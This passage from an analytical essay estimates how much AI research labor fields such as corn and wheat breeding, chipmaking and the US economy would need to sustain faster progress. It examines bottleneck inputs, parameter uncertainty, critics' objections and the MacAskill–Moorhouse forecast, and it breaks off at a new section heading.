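So far, we have assumed that AI labor can replace anything a field spends money on. But a field with 10,000 effective researchers might employ 8,000 people and spend the rest of its budget on equipment and materials. If that spending grows in proportion to M, AI labor has to substitute only for people, and the requirement for holding corn's rate constant falls from 16,900 to 13,500 researcher-equivalents. If it doesn't grow, the field needs more AI labor to make up for the experiments it can't run.

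A Cobb-Douglas function is the simplest way to describe this. It combines research labor L and all other inputs K as

I = L^s × K^(1−s)

where L, K and I are all multiples of today's amounts. The exponent s is the percentage by which research input rises when labor rises by 1%. If a field chooses its inputs to minimize costs, s is also labor's share of the research budget. With K fixed at 1, reaching an input multiple of M takes M^(1/s) times as much labor. The table gives this labor multiple in the tenth year.

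| Reference case | Hold, s = 1 | Hold, s = 0.8 | Hold, s = 0.5 | Double, s = 1 | Double, s = 0.8 | Double, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 15 |
| US economy | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 8.9 | 33 |
| Moore's law | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 13 | 61 |
| Corn, version 1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 14.5 | 28 | 210 |

At an s of 0.8, fixed equipment adds relatively little to the research labor a field needs. At 0.5, the field has to square its input multiple, which adds much more labor for ambitious targets. A tenfold rate of progress in wheat would then take about 74,000 times today's research labor instead of 270 times.

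To get a headcount, a planner has to multiply the increase by the number of people, not the number of effective researchers. With an s of 0.5, 10,000 effective researchers correspond to 5,000 people. Keeping corn's rate constant then takes about 31,000 AI researcher-equivalents and doubling it takes about a million, compared with 16,900 and 135,000 when labor is the only input.

Buying more equipment sharply reduces the labor a field needs. When s is 0.5, doubling the equipment halves that labor, so corn could double its rate with 105 times today's labor instead of 210 times.

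### When scarce inputs set a ceiling

In a Cobb-Douglas function, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, enough thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments.

Suppose instead that σ is 0.5, and labor and other inputs have equal weight. Research input is then

I = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ L + ½ ÷ K)

If K stays at 1, even unlimited labor only removes the first term and leaves I at 2. Research input can never more than double. Solving for labor gives

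L = M ÷ (2 − M)

Holding the rate for a decade takes 2.3 times today's labor in wheat, 5.6 times in the US economy and 76 times in chips. In corn, no amount of labor is enough, because the required M of 2.7 is above the ceiling. The σ of 0.5 and the equal weights are illustrative, not estimates for these fields.

The figure for chips is particularly sensitive to small changes in h because its M of 1.97 is close to 2. If h were 6.7% instead of 6.8%, chips would need 43 times today's labor, and at 6.9% they would need 317 times.

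A field that keeps its rate of progress constant reaches the ceiling when its required input has doubled. This takes between 7 years (corn) and 21 years (wheat). Doubling the rate of progress requires an M of 2 on the first day, so no amount of AI labor could double the rate in any of the four cases while other inputs stay fixed.

More generally, when σ is below 1 the ceiling on M is

(1 ÷ share of fixed inputs)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

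| σ | Ceiling if labor's share is 50% | Ceiling if labor's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 625 |
| 1 or more | none | none |

With a σ of 0.5 and a labor share of 80%, all four cases could maintain their current rates for a decade, but only wheat could double its rate for that long. With a σ of 0.8 and equal shares, all four could double their rates, but none could reach ten times today's rate. With a σ of 0.8 and a labor share of 80%, only wheat could sustain ten times its current rate for the decade.

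The same logic applies to whole economies. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a calculation by Jones that unlimited automation of all cognitive labor, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. The formula gives the same result when labor's share is one third and σ is 0.5.

The ceiling rises if the fixed inputs grow. In the example above, corn breeders who doubled their equipment and field trials over the decade could maintain their rate of progress with 4.1 times today's labor. Over longer periods, though, research input cannot keep growing faster than the scarce input, so field trials would eventually have to grow by 9.9% a year as well.

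### What is known about equipment and substitution

Equipment is a fairly small part of most academic research budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it made up about 6% of US academic spending in science and engineering in 2020. The share was 14% in chemistry, 15% in physics, and between 3% and 20% in most fields. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a study of Belgian firms that found an equipment share below 15%.

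These figures seem to favor an s of 0.8 or more, but they probably understate what AI labor cannot replace. They count capital equipment but not the land and growing season a plant breeder needs, or the patients a drug company needs. If σ is low, such inputs can also severely limit research even when they take up a small share of the budget. At a σ of 0.25, inputs that make up 20% of spending keep research input from rising by more than about 70%, however much AI labor is added.

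Research that uses deep learning depends more on capital. Besiroglu and colleagues compared progress in two computer vision tasks, recognizing images and locating objects in them, with the computing and human expertise behind each model. They estimate that a research organization in this field should spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computing.

In their combined estimates, a 1% increase in human expertise raised the rate of progress by about 0.28% to 0.30%. This suggests that doubling the rate of progress without more computing would take roughly 10 to 12 times as much expertise. The figure is a rough guide, because they inferred expertise from publication records and the measure has no natural unit.

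Besiroglu and colleagues see the greater role of capital as a reason to expect faster growth, because organizations can buy computers much faster than a country can train scientists. They calculate that widespread use of deep learning in research could raise US productivity growth to between 1.7 and 2 times its average since 1948. This is consistent with the labor multiples above, which assume that nobody buys more equipment. A large capital share reduces the effect of adding AI labor alone but increases the effect of expanding labor and computing together.

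Their estimates of σ are close to 1, and slightly above it where they have the most data. That would mean no ceiling, but the models they studied date from 2012 to 2021, when experiments were much smaller than those at leading AI companies now.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ at those companies from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so the change in computing per researcher should show how easily one can replace the other.

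Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ depended on how they measured computing. Using the raw amount, they estimated a σ of 2.58. With equal shares, corn research would need about 5 times today's labor to hold its rate and 38 times to double it, and adding labor could raise the rate without limit. But leading AI models have grown, and an experiment may have to be nearly as large as those models to be informative. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by the number of such experiments a company could run, they estimated a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

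We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. For planning purposes, σ in AI research is therefore close to unknown.

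No comparable estimate seems to exist for crops or chips, but there are reasons to expect σ to differ between fields. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into generating questions, ideas and designs, and testing them. They expect AI to help most where there is plenty of data, as in much of biology, and less in parts of physics where surprising observations are rare. AI also seems to help more with design, as AlphaFold does for proteins, than with choosing questions. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment will remain essential at some stages for about the next ten years, which is plausible, but much of the argument depends on it.

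They also expect stages such as experiments and clinical trials to hold back overall progress, possibly for a long time. Their basic equation gives a more optimistic result because it multiplies the productivities of the four stages, so a tenfold improvement in design alone would make research ten times as productive, even if testing were no faster. A σ below 1 between stages would fit their description of clinical trials better.

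Without an estimate of σ, a planner can still list the inputs that AI labor cannot supply, such as trial plots, factory time or patients, and ask how quickly each could grow. If an essential input will grow by 2% a year, the field probably can't reach a target that needs research input to grow by 10% a year for decades, however many AI researchers it has.

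## Putting a range on the answer

Sustaining ten times today's rate of progress for ten years takes an input multiple of 10 × e^(100 × h) when λ is 1. Because h is in the exponent, each percentage point of error in it changes the answer by a factor of about 2.7, and an error of 0.7 points doubles or halves it. Economists probably don't know h to within one percentage point for any of the four reference cases.

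The same error matters little for a modest target. Holding the rate for ten years takes a multiple of e^(10 × h), so an error of one percentage point in h changes the multiple by only about 10%. From here on, all multiples are for the tenfold, ten-year target with λ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Sampling error in the US estimate

Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to Bloom and colleagues' US data from 1948 to 2014. An ordinary regression works only if the technology level rises throughout, but US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so they added random shocks to the equation and searched for the parameter values that made the actual history most likely. To estimate how much the result could vary by chance, they repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of the data.

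| Parameter | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r, given that λ is above 0 | 0.251 | 0.056 |

The standard errors of β and λ are at least about half as large as the estimates, but the error in their ratio is only 22%. Productivity and research input rose almost in parallel, so a high β with a high λ fits the history about as well as a low β with a low λ. When two series have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for separating their effects is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ², which is only about 0.05 at the correlation of 0.974 mentioned earlier.

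A planner should therefore work from the error in r, which gives a range for h of 4.6% to 7.2%. Raising β by one standard error while lowering λ by one, and then doing the reverse, would give a range of 1.9% to 22%. Most of that wider range is spurious because the errors in β and λ tend to move together.

Even this narrower range for r gives a wide range for M, because r is in the exponent. US productivity grew by 1.41% a year over the period, so an r of 0.251 corresponds to an h of 5.6% and an M of about 2,750. Changing r by one standard error moves M down to 990 or up to 13,800. Changing it by two moves M down to 490 or up to 250,000, and the range between those values includes the central estimates for both chips and corn.

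The figure of 0.056 also depends on λ being above 0. λ was negative in 6 of the 100 repeated fits, which would mean that more research slows progress down. Including those fits raises the standard error of r to 17.4, and Erdil and colleagues explain that it should be infinite, because r is a ratio whose denominator can come close to zero. Their direct test of whether λ is zero gave a p-value of 0.13, so a link this strong would appear about 13% of the time even if research input had no effect. The range of 990 to 13,800 therefore depends on the assumption that research drives productivity.

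The next table applies the same 22% error in r to the other reference cases. The crop series are shorter than the US series, so their true errors may be larger. The US row uses the refitted estimate.

| Reference case | M with r one standard error higher | Central M | M with r one standard error lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 150 | 270 | 700 |
| US economy | 990 | 2,750 | 13,800 |
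| Moore's law | 2,600 | 9,000 | 63,000 |
| Corn, version 1 | 33,000 | 199,000 | 3.4 million |

The ranges for the US economy and chips overlap heavily, so sampling error alone makes their order uncertain. The ranges for wheat and corn don't overlap even at two standard errors.

The shortcut that Bloom and colleagues used to compute β adds little to this. Erdil and colleagues advise against the shortcut but calculate that it biases the US figure by only a few percent. A bias of 3% in β would change M by about 17%.

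### What to count, and over which years

Economists calculate sampling error on the assumption that they chose the right data. The two versions of the crop estimates use the same yields and differ only in which research they count, but they imply very different requirements for AI research labor.

| Crop | h, seed research only | M | h, with crop protection | M | Ratio of the two M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
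| Corn | 9.9% | 199,000 | 6.2% | 4,900 | 40 |
| Soybeans | 7.3% | 14,800 | 4.4% | 810 | 18 |
| Wheat | 6.1% | 4,500 | 3.3% | 270 | 16 |
| Cotton | 3.4% | 300 | −1.3% | 2.7 | 110 |

The 40-fold gap within corn is larger than the 33-fold gap between the reference cases for wheat and chips. Cotton has the widest gap because its β changes sign. With crop protection included, cotton research appears to get easier as yields rise, so the field would need ten times today's research on the first day, and that amount could then shrink by 13% a year. The 2.7 is the multiple of today's research it would need in the tenth year, but a planner would still have to find the tenfold input at the start. I would not plan on the later decline, because ten years at ten times the usual rate amounts to a century of progress, and the estimate rests on only forty years, during which cotton yield growth happened to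 speed up.

In chips, weighting research by semiconductor patents gives an M of 1,200, compared with 9,000 for the baseline and 20,000 for the broadest count. The figure for Intel alone would be 8 million, mostly because of a badly chosen starting date.

The chip estimate also changed between drafts of the same paper. In a January 2017 draft marked preliminary and incomplete, Bloom and colleagues reported that doubling chip density took more than 75 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research productivity was falling by about 10% a year. By September they had reduced these figures to 18 times and 6.8%. Both drafts put the growth in transistors at 35% a year, so the difference came from how much research they counted. This revision lowers M from 220,000 to 9,000, a factor of about 25.

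The ranking of fields changed too. In the January draft, research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year, half as fast as for chips. In the September draft, research productivity for corn on version 1 fell faster than for chips. Anyone who divided AI labor between the two fields using the January figures would have had to reverse their priorities eight months later.

The US figure hardly changed between drafts. The January draft gives a 48-fold fall in research productivity since the 1930s, which it converts to 5.3% a year, so the 5.3% in the September summary table may be left over from that draft. Using the September draft's other figure, 5.1%, would lower M from 2,000 to about 1,600.

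The choice of years matters much more for the US economy. According to the January draft, research productivity fell 9.2-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, so nearly all of the decline came in the first twenty years. The later period gives an h of about 2.3% and an M of 100, while the earlier one gives an h of 8.4% and an M of 46,000. Two decades are too short for a reliable estimate, and recessions distort productivity figures, but the difference is a reason not to treat a long average as a constant.

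Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the research input series that makes the equation fit best, but they find that often no available series fits significantly better than assuming that research has no effect. In those cases the planner has to use judgment, and the most defensible choice is the series that matches the research the AI labor would join.

### How far the critics can push the estimates

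Guzey and colleagues show how a few assumptions could overturn the chip result. They start from the 18-fold rise in researchers and adjust it four times. The last two columns of this table give h and M for each step, over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014.

| Adjustment, each added to the ones above | Rise in researchers | h | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18-fold | 6.8% | 9,000 |
| Leave out research outside semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 1,200 |
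| Assume half of the rest has nothing to do with chip density | 4-fold | 3.2% | 250 |
| Assume the average researcher now has a quarter as many ideas | none | 0% | 10 |
| Assume older, more bureaucratic firms halve output again | halved | −1.6% | 2 |

Only the first adjustment rests on data, and Bloom and colleagues had already made it as a check. Guzey and colleagues call the rest a hypothetical exercise and consider it implausible that the number of researchers stayed constant. But the second assumption is not far-fetched, because the industry now also makes sensors, solar cells and power supplies. Guzey and colleagues also found that one research series counts 102,000 researchers in 2014 at Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but pay others to manufacture them. With just these two adjustments, chips would need a smaller multiple than wheat.

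The third assumption concerns talent. Measuring research by spending already gives less weight to weaker researchers if they earn less, but Guzey and colleagues argue that pay varies far less than ability. In 1976, Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, when the average man with a four-year degree earned about $20,500. If the best engineers have since left chips for software, the chip industry could be spending much more on research without getting proportionally more research done.

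If weaker recruits caused part of the historical decline, that part would not continue as AI labor expanded, because copies of a program don't become less able as their number grows. The right h for an AI workforce would then be lower than the historical one.

In a September 2021 response, which Guzey and colleagues published with their essay, Bloom and colleagues said they saw no forceful argument against their main point that sustaining exponential growth takes growing research effort. They also asked whether anyone really believes that the world had as many researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. They added that where growth has been linear, exponential growth is even harder.

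The reply seems convincing that h is above zero, which is what their paper needed, but it doesn't defend the particular value a planner needs. An h of 3.2% and an h of 6.8% are both consistent with the reply, but they give values of M that differ 36-fold.

The critics' other main objection is to total factor productivity, the measure of output used for the US economy. Guzey and colleagues point out that it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while crop yields rose by 16% and the number of transistors on a chip went from 3,500 to 134,000. Total factor productivity also leaves out most of the value of free products. Wikipedia may even lower measured output, because it replaced encyclopedias that people used to buy.

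These are good reasons to doubt the size of the US estimate, but they can hardly reverse its sign. Research input rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while measured productivity growth slowed from 1.82% to 1.01% a year. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth in the 2000s must have been about 42% a year. A smaller measurement error would still matter for planning. If true growth was 3.6%, twice the rate of the 1930s, h would be about 3.3% and M about 280 instead of 2,000. But official statistics would then have missed a large amount of growth, 2.6 percentage points every year.

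### Scarcer ideas or slower growth

Research might also have kept producing ideas while something else held growth back. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested this by studying how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth. They linked US patents to Census records of private employers from 1977 to 2021. Their data follow the familiar pattern, with research spending roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

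They found no sign that ideas, as measured by patents, had become scarcer. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose by about half. Within a given firm, 10% more research spending went with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s. But publicly traded firms had fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start, so studies that cover only those firms would miss the overall rise.

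The link from ideas to growth did not weaken either. At the start of the period, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. At the end, they had 3.7 points more. But from 2002 on, other influences tended to pull growth down. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because very large firms can keep competitors out.

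They also object to how economists estimate β. To their knowledge, no one has tied slower output growth directly to a rise in A. Economists infer β from the gap between research and growth, so they can always match the data by choosing a different β for each field and period.

The patent results conflict with a positive β less than they seem to. In the equation, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), which rises with A as long as β is below 1. More patents per research dollar therefore suggest that β is low, but not necessarily zero. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research can produce more patents without raising the percentage growth rate of the patent stock. They report that the national stock did grow faster over the period, but its growth rate would have had to triple along with research spending for research productivity to stay constant in percentage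 terms.

Patents also miss inventions that firms keep secret. The estimates are correlations, and they may partly reflect firms raising both research spending and patenting after finding a promising technology. Patenting shifted between industries too. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents, those that differ most from earlier patents and resemble later ones, fell from 73% to 12%. The economy may keep finding ideas by moving into new fields even as ideas get harder to find in established ones such as chipmaking and wheat breeding. The study is therefore better evidence about the US economy than about a single established field.

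If Fort and colleagues are right about the economy, its h of 5.3% is too high for a planner who wants inventions. A drag from regulation or market power does not get stronger when researchers work faster, so the planner should not multiply it by ten along with the rate of progress.

For a planner who wants economic growth, the case for adding AI labor changes in a more complicated way. By the study's accounting, firms' own new patents predicted only 27% of the growth in patenting firms' sales over four decades. Doubling the flow of ideas would then raise growth by about a quarter. With the other sources of growth unchanged, raising growth tenfold would take about 34 times the current contribution from ideas. That is more than the initial tenfold jump in the standard equation but far less than the factor of 2,000 required once rising difficulty is included. The 27% excludes any benefit that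 firms get from each other's ideas, so 34 may be too high. The estimate of 34 also assumes that ideas would remain as easy to find and as useful at 34 times the current flow, which nobody has observed.

### Difficulty that comes with progress and difficulty that comes with time

The previous calculation is an example of a more general problem. As the fourth section explained, faster progress makes research get harder faster only if progress, not the passage of time, causes the difficulty.

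Crop pests plausibly make research harder as time passes. Guzey and colleagues point out that weeds and insects evolve resistance to the chemicals farmers use, so yields would fall if breeders and chemists stopped work. Part of crop research therefore only maintains current yields, and that part may have grown.

Suppose twenty years ago the invented field had 500 researchers, no resistance problem, and yields that rose by 2% a year. Today it has 1,000 researchers and yields still rise by 2% a year, but resistance would now cut them by 2% a year if research stopped. The researchers are therefore producing gains of 4% a year, so each one achieves as much as before. An economist who looked only at yields would see research double while progress stayed the same, and calculate an h of 3.5% and an M of 320. But the field needs gains of only 22% a year, 20% for progress and 2% to offset resistance,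 which requires 5.5 times as many researchers. If resistance keeps worsening at the same pace for another decade, the field will need a little under 6 times as many.

Real resistance is probably a mixture, because it also depends on how heavily farmers use each chemical. If faster progress led farmers to spray more, resistance could develop faster.

If a share p of h comes from progress and the rest from time, the multiple for a rate k times today's becomes

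M = k × e^((p × k + 1 − p) × h × T)

| Reference case | All of h from progress | Three quarters | Half | One quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 270 | 130 | 61 | 29 |
| US economy | 2,000 | 610 | 180 | 56 |
| Moore's law | 9,000 | 1,900 | 420 | 91 |
| Corn, version 1 | 199,000 | 21,000 | 2,300 | 250 |
| Corn's multiple ÷ wheat's | 735 | 170 | 38 | 9 |

In corn, halving h lowers the requirement 86-fold, about twice the effect of switching between the two versions of the research data. It also narrows the gap between the fields.

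Bloom and colleagues lean toward progress as the cause. In the January draft, they suggest that research productivity in chips fell so fast because the industry expanded its research so much and used up the easier ideas. But progress in chips was steady, so the record would look the same if the difficulty came entirely from the passage of time.

A better test compares fast and slow periods in the same field. If difficulty comes from progress and β is constant, research productivity should fall more slowly when progress is slow. In the US economy, research productivity fell fastest between the 1960s and the 1980s, a period that includes the years when measured productivity did not grow. This is some evidence against progress being the only cause, though the oil shocks and recessions of those years may explain it instead. I would take both explanations seriously and report a result for each.

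### Reporting the result

An error in h multiplies M by some factor, so it is natural to report M as a median with an interval on a logarithmic scale, such as "3,000, give or take a factor of four". The standard deviation of the exponent, s, is 100 times that of h. If the error in h is roughly normally distributed, a 90% interval runs from the median divided by e^(1.645 × s) to the median multiplied by e^(1.645 × s).

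The mean is a poor summary because a few extreme cases dominate it. It is e^(s²/2) times the median. For the refitted US data, s is about 1.3, so the mean is 2.4 times the median. If s were 3, the mean would be 90 times the median. The US mean may not be finite, because h equals g ÷ r and M grows without limit as r approaches zero.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For corn, suppose the planner considers both versions equally likely to be right. The central h is then 8.05%, halfway between 6.2% and 9.9%, and the choice of version creates an error of 1.85 percentage points. A sampling error of 22% of h, taken from the US data, is about 1.8 points. Combining the two gives an s of about 2.6. The median M is then 31,000, with a 90% interval from 450 to 2.2 million and a mean of about 870,000. If the goal is to hold corn's rate of progress, the same uncertainty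 gives a median of 2.2 and an interval from 1.5 to 3.4.

The same method gives wheat a median of 1,100 and an interval from 60 to 20,000, which overlaps the lower part of corn's interval. However, the ranking of the two crops is more reliable than either number. If the errors in the two crops were independent, there would be about an 86% chance that corn needs the larger multiple. If the same version is right for both crops, the chance rises to about 94%, because corn has the higher h on either version. A planner who compares fields should therefore use the same kind of research series for each.

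Some uncertainties are better handled with separate results than included in the interval. One is whether research gets harder as progress accumulates or as time passes, because an average of the two results would describe neither case. Another is whether β is negative, as it might be in a cotton-like case.

A reported multiple is hard to interpret without the following details:

- the research series and the years it covers
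- the value of λ, and whether it applies to the past, to AI labor or to both
- the target rate, how long it lasts, and whether M refers to the final year or an average
- the share of h that comes from progress
- whether equipment, field trials and other inputs grow along with labor

λ needs particular care because studies use the word "elasticity" for different things. The 0.48 that Fort and colleagues estimate describes a single firm. Taken as λ, it would raise the initial jump for a tenfold rate from 10 to about 120, but a whole field can also grow by adding firms, which may run into diminishing returns more slowly.

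For corn, a complete result could read: "Ten times the 1969–2009 average rate of yield growth, sustained for ten years, requires about 30,000 times today's research input in the tenth year (90% interval: 500 to 2 million). This estimate gives equal weight to the seed-only and the broader research series, sets λ to 1 throughout, assumes that all difficulty comes from progress, and lets field trials grow with labor. If half of the difficulty comes with time, the requirement falls to about 800 times today's input (90% interval: 80 to 9,000)."

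## Comparing the requirement with the supply of AI labor

AI labor that grows tenfold a year multiplies 30,000-fold in about four and a half years, so a requirement as large as corn's could be only a few years away. If the supply of AI labor grows G-fold a year, and one field needs R times as much of it as another, the supply reaches the larger requirement

ln(R) ÷ ln(G)

years after the smaller one. The table gives this delay in years for corn (version 1) behind wheat (version 2), for two fields of equal size and the labor they need in the tenth year.

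| Yearly growth of AI labor | Hold the rate (R = 4.3) | Double it (R = 4.7) | 5 times (R = 28) | 10 times (R ≈ 740) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 10-fold | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 25-fold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

At a tenfold rate of progress, the two crops' multiples differ by a factor of 735, but this corresponds to a delay of only 2.9 years between the crops if AI labor grows tenfold a year, and 6 years if it grows threefold. Differences in field size convert to years in the same way. If wheat research were ten times larger than corn research, the delay at tenfold growth would be one year shorter.

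Corn could start as early as wheat. Both crops need the same tenfold jump in research input on the first day. After that, corn's research input has to grow 2.7-fold a year and wheat's 1.4-fold. AI labor can supply both as long as it keeps growing threefold a year.

The difference becomes permanent if the supply of AI labor stops growing. Suppose it levels off once each field has 10,000 times today's research input. Wheat, chips and the US economy could all sustain ten times their normal rate of progress for the full decade. Corn could sustain that rate for about seven years, and its rate of progress would then halve within about a year.

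### A forecast that starts from the supply

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* works in the opposite direction, assuming a growth rate for AI research effort and calculating how much progress follows. It uses the same equation, with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy. Human research effort normally grows by 4% a year (h = 4%), which sustains productivity growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

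The forecast covers the decade after AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, a point that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing. Each year, models become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power available to run them doubles, which together multiply AI research effort by 5. One footnote could be read as applying this factor to the whole decade, but their table gives a ten-million-fold increase over the decade, which matches ten years of fivefold growth (5^10 is about 9.8 million).

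They calculate that fivefold growth every year raises productivity about 50-fold in ten years, equal to over 300 years of progress at the normal rate. If growth is instead fivefold over the whole decade, the same equation gives only about 15 years of normal progress.

The figure of 50 seems to come from calculating in yearly steps, which gives a 49-fold rise. With continuous growth, productivity rises about 33-fold, equal to 280 years of normal progress. The difference changes little about the forecast, since either result is far more than a century of progress in a decade.

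To repeat the calculation for a single field, let Y be the number of years of normal progress it makes in T years. If research input starts at today's level and grows G-fold a year, then

Y = ln(1 + λ × h × W) ÷ (λ × h), where W = (G^(λ × T) − 1) ÷ (λ × ln(G))

W is the total of M^λ, the research input adjusted for duplication, over the whole period. The next table uses a λ of 0.75 and keeps each field's published h. The last column gives the yearly growth in research input that would produce exactly a century of normal progress in the decade.

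| Field | h | Y at 3-fold growth | Y at 5-fold growth | Y at 25-fold growth | Yearly growth needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 3.3% | 192 | 331 | 790 | 2.1-fold |
| Economy, with MacAskill and Moorhouse's values | 4.0% | 164 | 279 | 658 | 2.2-fold |
| US economy | 5.3% | 131 | 218 | 504 | 2.5-fold |
| Moore's law | 6.8% | 107 | 175 | 398 | 2.8-fold |
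| Corn, version 1 | 9.9% | 79 | 125 | 278 | 3.8-fold |

Every field makes more than a century of normal progress at fivefold growth, but corn falls short at threefold growth. The 25-fold column corresponds to MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, in which AI also speeds up its own development. By the end of the decade, that scenario has about ten million times as much AI labor as the conservative one but yields only a little over twice as much progress.

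These figures don't account for physical limits. For wheat, 331 normal years of progress would raise yields to nearly 20 times today's, which is almost certainly more than the plant can produce.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that a century in a decade requires about 600 times today's research effort, well below the 4,300 times given earlier for the US economy with the same λ. About a third of the difference, on a logarithmic scale, arises because they compound annually. They multiply the initial jump of 21.5 by 1.4^10, while continuous compounding gives 21.5 × e^4, or about 1,200. The rest comes from their using an h of 4% instead of 5.3%.

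### Why the gap between fields looks small from the supply side

In the table, wheat makes 2.6 times as much progress as corn with the same growth in labor, although a tenfold rate in corn takes 735 times as large a multiple. Both figures come from the same equation. After Y years of normal progress, a field whose progress rate is k times today's has

Y = ln(M) ÷ h − ln(k) ÷ (λ × h)

If the field is progressing at least as fast as today, k is at least 1, so the second term cannot increase Y, and Y is at most ln(M) ÷ h. For the same M, this limit is three times as high in wheat as in corn, because corn's h is three times wheat's. With ten million times today's research input, the limit is 488 years for wheat and 163 years for corn.

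Progress therefore grows with the logarithm of labor, and the labor required grows exponentially with progress. Because h is in the exponent, a threefold difference in h can change the labor needed for a given amount of progress by a factor of hundreds. The same difference changes the progress from a given amount of labor only threefold, because that calculation divides by h.

The effect of uncertainty about h shrinks in the same way. For corn, the previous section's 90% interval for the tenfold target ran from 450 to 2.2 million times today's input. If research input grows fivefold a year, the same uncertainty in h gives a range of roughly 100 to 290 years of normal progress. An estimate of h that is nearly useless for setting a research budget can therefore still support a useful forecast for corn.

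A field would also keep most of its progress if it received much less labor than assumed. If corn and wheat breeders received only a tenth of the assumed research input throughout the decade, corn breeders would lose 23 of their 125 years and wheat breeders would lose 70 of their 331.

But the forecast is much less robust to a change in the equation itself. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try the logarithmic version described earlier, in which research never gets harder. Multiplying research effort by ten million then raises the rate of progress only about 13-fold, and they concede that the case for a century in a decade no longer seems clear. The average rate over the decade is lower than that final rate, so if research effort grows fivefold a year, this version yields about 70 years of normal progress. If research also gets harder, the result falls to about 41 years for wheat and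 25 for corn.

They use the logarithmic version to represent research that has to wait for experiments that more thinking cannot speed up. Their main reply is that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. They argue that a century's worth of development could happen in a decade, even with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. They also expect AI researchers to reuse existing data and design much better experiments. The point about averages is reasonable for a forecast of the whole economy, but it is little help to someone planning corn research, whose field may be one of the slow ones.

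### How fast the supply is growing

The number of AI researchers that companies can run depends on how much computing hardware they have and how much computing each researcher needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computing available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability fell about tenfold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) for a version of GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 a slightly better model cost about $0.04. Together, the growth in computing and the fall in cost would let companies run 25 times as many equally able AI researchers each year.

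The hardware estimate is more reliable than the efficiency estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold annual growth in the stock of AI chips, slightly faster than the 2025 figure. The efficiency estimate is based on a model far less capable than a researcher, and the prices behind it also reflect profit margins and competition.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that AI labor grows 25-fold a year assumes that running costs fall roughly in proportion to the growth in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). In a footnote, they give a less favorable relationship for language models, in which halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. By that relationship, the tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute makes models only about 3 times as cheap to run, and AI labor would grow about 8-fold a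 year.

G is therefore plausibly between about 3, if only the hardware grows, and 25. It could be higher if newer models are also more capable, since one better researcher may be worth more than several average ones. Suppose a field with 10,000 effective researchers could already get a million AI researcher-equivalents. At tenfold growth, it would have enough AI labor to progress ten times as fast after about five months if it had the same h as wheat, and after a little over three years if it had the same h as corn. At threefold growth, it would take 11 months and about seven years.

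Growth this fast may not last that long. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to reach limits on electricity and other inputs after growing another 10,000-fold, probably well within a decade. Algorithms could keep improving after that.

Some recent growth also comes from companies shifting hardware they already have. For example, the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it cannot grow 100-fold again. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of AI companies' research budgets goes to running AI models, so it is hard to know how much more hardware companies could shift.

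### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

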